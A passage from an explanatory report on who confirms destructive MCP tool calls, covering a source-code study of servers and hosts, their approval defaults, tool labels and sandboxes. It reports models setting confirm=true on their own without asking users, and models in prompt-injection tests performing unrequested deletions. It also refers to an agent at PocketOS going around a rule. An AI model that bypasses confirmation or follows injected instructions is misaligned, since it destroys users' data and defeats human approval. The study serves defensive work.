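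*Exposed by Design* (2026) points out that source code and registry entries also can't show which access controls a running server enforces. A tool may match its description and still do more than the user authorized, which *My Credentials, Please* (2026) treats as a separate question.

Permissions work even if the label is false. If the firm gives `query_data` a read-only database account, the database will reject any attempt to change the salaries. As far as data loss is concerned, the host can then skip its prompt without trusting the server's author. But the account doesn't stop the tool from sending the salaries to someone else.

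The limit has to apply where the data is. For a server that runs elsewhere, that means limiting the credentials it receives, which can easily be too broad, as PocketOS's token was. Even for local files, users can't assume that their application has a sandbox. Huang and colleagues couldn't confirm one in any of the seven applications, although they relied on documentation rather than tests.

Permissions help least with tools that have to change data. An account that lets `update_contacts` change the bankrupt supplier's contacts would normally let it change all 12,000, so a person or a program still has to check the call before it runs.

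## Who asks before a destructive call: servers, hosts or nobody

Either the host or the server can ask a person before a tool runs. The host can show an approval prompt before it forwards the call. The server can use elicitation, an MCP request that the host relays to the user. The two don't coordinate, so the server can't tell whether the host has already asked, and some hosts don't relay elicitation requests. The MCP specification recommends that a person should be able to refuse any call, but it makes neither program responsible for asking. It also doesn't specify whether a server that can't reach anyone should go ahead or refuse.

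In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues read the source code of servers and hosts to find out how often a person gets to decide whether a destructive call runs. They count a tool as destructive if some call could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands.

### Five tiers of confirmation

The researchers sort destructive tools by what the server does under its default settings. The examples in this table are five hypothetical versions of a tool that deletes a contact.

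| Tier | What the server does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Nothing | Deletes the contact as soon as the call arrives |
| T1 | Sends a destructive label but never asks | Does the same, but the definition includes `destructiveHint: true` |
| T2 | Demands something the model can supply itself | Refuses until the call includes `confirm=true` |
| T3 | Asks the user if the host relays elicitation, and otherwise runs | Asks in one host and deletes without asking in another |
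| T4 | Refuses unless a person has answered | Replies that it deleted nothing because the host can't ask |

T3 fails open and T4 fails closed. A T4 server can also reach the user without the host's help, for example through a web approval page.

T2 doesn't require a person's approval, though it can look like a safeguard to the server's author. The first call fails and returns an instruction to repeat it with `confirm=true`, and the model sends the second call itself. A preview that returns a token has the same weakness if the model can send the token back, and so does a `dry_run` option that the model can switch off. In 135 of 160 test runs where the user had asked for a deletion, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash set `confirm=true` in its first call without asking the user.

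A preview can still help if it gives the model new information, for example that the filter matches 12,000 contacts. A bare confirmation flag adds no information, so a model that has misunderstood the task will confirm its own mistake.

### Servers that leave the question to the host

MCP's official registry listed 29,242 GitHub repositories, of which 17,554 were suitable for the study. Yao and colleagues took the 200 with the most stars and 800 others at random. A rule-based program found 16,711 tools in these 1,000 repositories and flagged 1,995 as possibly destructive. The researchers drew 366 of the flagged tools for closer reading. One model from OpenAI and one from Google classified each tool separately, and Claude Opus 5.5 settled their disagreements. This process classified 269 tools as destructive.

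The program had missed most of the destructive tools in the 40 repositories that the researchers checked in full, so they added the missed tools to their estimate. The resulting estimate is that 90% of destructive tools have no server-side confirmation (95% interval 82 to 95). About 70% are T0, 20% are T1 and 8.9% are T2, while T3 and T4 together make up less than 1%.

The 90% total is more certain than the split between T0 (interval 43 to 88%) and T1 (6 to 44%). The missed tools came from only 17 repositories, and a single large one can shift many tools from one tier to the other. If any one of the 17 is left out, the total stays between 87 and 91%.

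The AI classification seems reliable enough for this purpose. Two people checked 60 tools without seeing the models' answers and chose the same tier as the models for 58. They disagreed with the models about whether an action was destructive in five cases. Each time, the models had called it destructive and the people considered it reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project. Correcting for this would remove about 12% of the flagged tools that the study counts as destructive.

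Only 36 of the 1,000 repositories mention elicitation, and 19 of those contain a total of 168 tools that use it by default before a destructive action. When the host can't relay the question, 38 of these tools refuse to run, 100 accept a flag from the model instead, and 30 run anyway, so about three quarters can run without a person's answer.

Some server authors expect the host to ask for confirmation before a destructive call. According to its instructions, a server that controls QGIS, a mapping program, skips its own confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". Most of the hosts in the study don't gate these calls.

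### What hosts do by default

The researchers chose 41 popular open-source hosts. Of these, 25 are finished applications, such as coding agents and chat programs, and 16 are software development kits (SDKs), which developers use to build their own agents. An AI coding agent traced what happens to an ordinary MCP call in a fresh installation of each host. A second agent, from another company, repeated the work for 20 of the hosts, and its results matched the first agent's for all 20.

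| What happens by default | Applications | SDKs |
|---|---|---|
| The host prompts | 7 | 0 |
| The host decides from the tool's labels | 1 | 0 |
| A language model decides | 1 | 0 |
| No approval step | 16 | 16 |

The applications that prompt include VS Code, Gemini CLI and Zed. Those without an approval step include Cline, Goose, LibreChat and n8n.

The applications are better evidence than the SDKs, because SDK makers can reasonably leave approval to whoever builds the application. Twelve of the 16 SDKs offer an approval option or a place to insert a check, but the study can't show how many developers use them. The results for applications are consistent with another study, cited by Yao and colleagues, in which Majeed and colleagues found a blocking approval step in 37.2% of MCP client applications on GitHub.

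A few hosts without a general approval step have narrower checks. LobeHub, for example, asks the user before running a blacklisted shell command or using a path to a credential file, but not before an ordinary delete call to a server the user has added. Its developers wrote the checks for familiar commands, so they don't cover a new tool, just as the rule about git commands at PocketOS didn't.

In 39 of the 41 hosts, a destructive label changed nothing on the path the researchers traced. Some of these hosts prompt with or without the label, and the rest ignore it. Accurately setting `destructiveHint: true` will therefore probably not change what the host does. Labels that make a tool look safe can have more effect, since VS Code skips its prompt for tools marked read-only.

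### Codex CLI reads the labels, Qwen Code uses a model

OpenAI's Codex CLI, a coding agent for the terminal, is the only host in the study that uses a tool's labels to decide whether to ask. It asks for approval unless the tool is labelled non-destructive and also either read-only or closed-world. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* adds that a destructive label always leads to a request for approval, even if the server has also labelled the tool read-only.

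On the contacts server described earlier, Codex would run `search_contacts` and `create_contact` without asking. It would ask before `update_contacts` and `purge_contacts`, which have destructive labels, and before `sync_contacts`, which has none. If the author had wrongly labelled `update_contacts` non-destructive and closed-world, Codex would run the call with the empty filter without asking.

In July, OpenAI added a mode to Codex that runs tools labelled read-only and prompts for everything else, according to Vaughan's blog post *The Writes Mode* (2026). This mode would catch the mislabelled update, but it would also prompt before every new contact. A tool falsely labelled read-only would still run without a prompt. For firms that don't want an agent to use destructive tools at all, Vaughan's *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* describes a setting that makes any tool labelled destructive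 unavailable.

Qwen Code began as a copy of Gemini CLI, but its developers replaced the confirmation prompt with a classifier, a language model that decides whether a call may run. The researchers put it in its own category because the decision comes from outside the acting model but not from a person. They didn't measure how good its decisions are. Unlike a label, a classifier can take a call's arguments into account and might notice an empty filter. But like the agent, it has to work out what an unfamiliar tool will do with that filter. Its verdict could also depend on how the call is written, as happened with Demirkiran and Ernstberger's guards.

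Codex users can choose a similar arrangement, OpenAI's *Auto-review*, in which a second Codex agent reviews requests that would otherwise go to a person, including MCP calls whose labels require approval. The reviewer sees a condensed record of the session and can look up missing facts without changing anything. If it refuses a request, Codex tells the main agent not to seek the same result by a workaround, an instruction that fits the PocketOS case well. After three refusals in a row, Codex stops the main agent's turn. OpenAI warns that the reviewer can make mistakes and doesn't guarantee security.

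### One database deletion in three hosts

Yao and colleagues describe a database server in the registry that offers a tool for deleting a whole database. The tool is T3, so it asks the user first only when the host relays elicitation. If the host doesn't, and an agent calls the tool on the production database after mistaking it for a test copy, the tool deletes the database without asking.

In Gemini CLI, the host prompts the user before it forwards the call. If the user allows it, the server detects that Gemini CLI doesn't relay elicitation requests and deletes the database immediately, so the host's prompt is the user's only chance to stop the deletion.

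Goose has no approval step, so the call goes straight to the server. The server sends its confirmation question, which Goose shows to the user. If the user says no, the database stays intact. Again, the user has one chance to stop the call, but only because the server's author wrote the question.

Cline neither prompts nor relays elicitation. The call reaches the server, which has no way to ask and deletes the database. The same would happen in LibreChat, and in an agent built with the OpenAI Agents SDK or Semantic Kernel if its developer had left the defaults alone. (VS Code both prompts and relays elicitation, so its user would normally get two questions about one deletion.)

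The author could make the tool fail-closed, which would protect the database in Cline. But in Gemini CLI, the server would refuse the deletion even after the user approved it, because the server isn't informed of the approval. The author therefore has to choose between a tool that is unsafe in some hosts and one that is useless in others. The researchers suggest that MCP should let a host declare that it obtains human approval, so that a server would have to refuse only where nobody had been asked. The server would have to rely on that declaration, much as hosts have to rely on labels.

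### What happened when the agents ran

To check their reading of the code, the researchers ran seven hosts against a harmless test server with a tool that deletes notes. Under default settings, the coding agent opencode and four SDKs deleted the requested note without asking for confirmation, even though the tool was labelled destructive. Crush and Codex CLI showed an approval dialog first, and cancelling it prevented the call. The only unexpected result was that the tested release of opencode lacked the elicitation support the researchers had found in its code.

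Hosts also differ when they run without an interactive user. Codex CLI refused the deletion in this case, but Crush's code approves calls automatically, so an overnight job might stop in Codex CLI and delete the data in Crush.

The researchers then tested prompt injection with five low-cost models in four SDKs. The agent read material containing an instruction to make a second deletion, which the user hadn't requested. Four of the models carried out that deletion in 479 of their 960 combined runs, ranging from 10 of 240 for Gemma 4 26B to 215 of 240 for GPT-4o-mini. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash never attempted it in its 240 runs.

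These rates are a poor guide to how more capable models would behave, but the runs do show that little else prevented a deletion once the model attempted it. When the server had only a destructive label, all 180 attempts succeeded. When it required `confirm=true`, 127 of 169 attempts succeeded, even though the injected text hadn't mentioned the flag. The SDK made little difference, with 105 to 126 unwanted deletions in each.

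### Which change would help most

The researchers also paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each host and checked whether a person had to approve the call by default. Across the 25 applications, 60.7% of pairs had no enforced human approval. A host prompt covered 31.9%, and a server prompt covered only 2.9%. With the SDKs included, the share with no enforced approval was 74.9%.

Adding seven closed-source products, including Claude Code, Claude Desktop and Cursor, lowers the figure for applications to 47.5%, which implies that the seven contribute almost no unapproved pairs. The researchers had to rely on documentation for these products, which is weaker evidence than code. The study also covers only MCP calls, so it can't show whether Cursor would have asked about the `curl` command at PocketOS.

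The drop from 60.7% to 47.5% shows how much the result depends on the list of hosts. Each pair counts equally, no matter how many people use the application. The figures are also for default settings, but some users turn prompts on, and others choose "always allow" and stop seeing them.

The researchers then calculated how the result for the 25 applications would change if everyone on one side changed their defaults:

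| Change | Destructive tools that run unapproved | Destructive tools that the server refuses to run | Non-destructive flagged tools for which the user is asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host relays elicitation | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| Every host prompts unless the label says a tool is safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool fails closed | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

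Relaying elicitation would change little because so few servers use it. Making every tool fail closed would prevent every unapproved call, but most tools would stop working. (The calculation leaves out tools that already have their own channel to the user.) Prompting by default works far better than either and only requires hosts to treat an unlabelled tool as destructive, which is already MCP's default.

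The remaining 5.4% are tools that the researchers judged destructive but that are labeled read-only or non-destructive. Some of these labels may be false, while others, such as those on tools that send messages, may be defensible under MCP's narrower definition of "destructive". When the researchers included the tools their program failed to flag, the share across all hosts rose to at least 10.6%.

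Users would probably see more prompts than the table suggests. The 82.6% covers only tools that the program had flagged as suspicious. The host would also ask before every unlabelled search or lookup, and about half of the registry's tools outside its largest publisher have no label. An agent that makes 30 searches with an unlabelled tool and then one update would prompt the user 31 times, and only the last prompt matters. An accurate read-only label on the search tool would reduce that to one prompt. The cautious default is therefore bearable only if server authors label their harmless tools.

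Server authors have had little reason to label their tools. Vaughan (2026), in *MCP readOnlyHint in Codex CLI*, describes a cycle in which authors skip labels because most clients ignore them, and clients ignore labels because most servers omit them. Codex CLI now offers an incentive by running tools labelled read-only in parallel. This gives authors a reason to label read-only tools accurately, but also to mislabel slow tools as read-only. OpenAI checks some labels itself, and its plugin rules list incorrect or missing labels as a common cause of rejection.

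### ChatGPT, VS Code and Claude

ChatGPT's developer mode treats every tool without a read-only label as a write, and according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode*, writes need confirmation by default. The user can let ChatGPT remember an approval for the rest of the conversation. A remembered approval covers every later call to that tool, so someone who approves a correction to one phone number and ticks "remember" has also approved the later call with the empty filter.

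The rules for ordinary users are less definite. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four settings, from asking before every action to allowing everything. The default is "Allow low-risk actions", under which ChatGPT may require confirmation for higher-risk actions or refuse them. Editing or deleting a record can need extra review. For servers that a firm connects itself, OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT* says only that ChatGPT "may ask", depending on the permissions, the context and the possible impact. A server's author can't tell from the label alone whether a person will see the call.

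According to the same page, ChatGPT protects against tools that change after approval. When an administrator approves a server for a workspace, ChatGPT stores a copy of the server's tool definitions. New tools stay off until an administrator enables them, and changes to existing tools appear as a comparison with the old version.

OpenAI's *Build an MCP server* says that labels don't replace confirmation in the server and that server authors should require confirmation for consequential writes. OpenAI runs a major host, ChatGPT, yet wants servers to confirm, while the QGIS server's author expects hosts to do it. The guide also asks authors to set `destructiveHint` on any tool whose outcome is irreversible or hard to reverse. That is broader than MCP's own definition and would include sending an email.

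By default, VS Code asks the user to confirm any action that an approval setting doesn't already allow. VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes two alternatives, one in which a language model checks each call and refers doubtful ones to the user, and one that allows everything. Sessions that run in a separate copy of the project always allow everything. The manual prompt shows the tool's name and input, so an attentive user could spot an empty filter. The traced code skips the prompt for read-only tools, but VS Code's *Integrate MCP servers with Copilot* advises developers not to rely on this, because organisation policies and earlier approvals also affect the outcome.

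The evidence about how Claude uses labels is mostly second-hand. Anthropic tells Claude Code users to verify that they trust a server before connecting it. In *MCP plugin*, a discussion about the content-management system Payload, a developer writes that claude.ai uses the labels to group tools and decide when to ask for confirmation. Vaughan reports that Claude Code uses the read-only label to run tools in parallel. That use concerns speed, so it doesn't show whether a destructive label would make Claude Code ask for confirmation.

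### The case for fewer prompts

According to Model Context Protocol, some developers of autonomous agents prefer sandboxes to prompts, and they have some good arguments. In *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, a ChatGPT user complains about having to confirm every small edit to planning pages in Notion, a note-taking service, and says they approve the request every time. A prompt that the user always approves takes time and is unlikely to stop the rare bad edit.

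A sandbox limits what commands can do even if nobody is watching, the model misses the danger and no label marks it. By default, Codex CLI can write only in the current project's folder and can't use the network. It edits files and runs commands in that folder without asking, so a mistaken deletion can still destroy unsaved work there, but it can't affect the rest of the drive. The sandbox also makes Git's records read-only. Commands that need the network require approval, so these defaults would have blocked the `curl` request at PocketOS until somebody allowed it.

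By the same logic, OpenAI advises users who get too many approval requests for routine actions to adjust the boundary, for example by adding one more folder that the agent may write to, instead of getting used to approving everything. Approvals should stay narrow, because allowing one specific test command is safer than allowing every command that starts with `curl`.

A sandbox is a much weaker reason to turn off prompts for MCP tools. Codex's sandbox limits the commands the model writes, and VS Code's covers terminal commands but not every tool, so neither would stop a call to `update_contacts`. Someone who turns off all prompts because the sandbox is on removes the only check on that call.

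Narrower approvals could reduce the number of prompts while keeping that check. The Notion user suggests allowing updates to selected pages, or bulk edits for the next 30 minutes. VS Code lets people approve one terminal command, one website or one folder, because it examines each request separately. For an MCP server, they can approve either a single tool or all of the server's tools. A user who wants to stop confirming changes to single contacts therefore has to approve every use of `update_contacts`, including the call that changes all 12,000.
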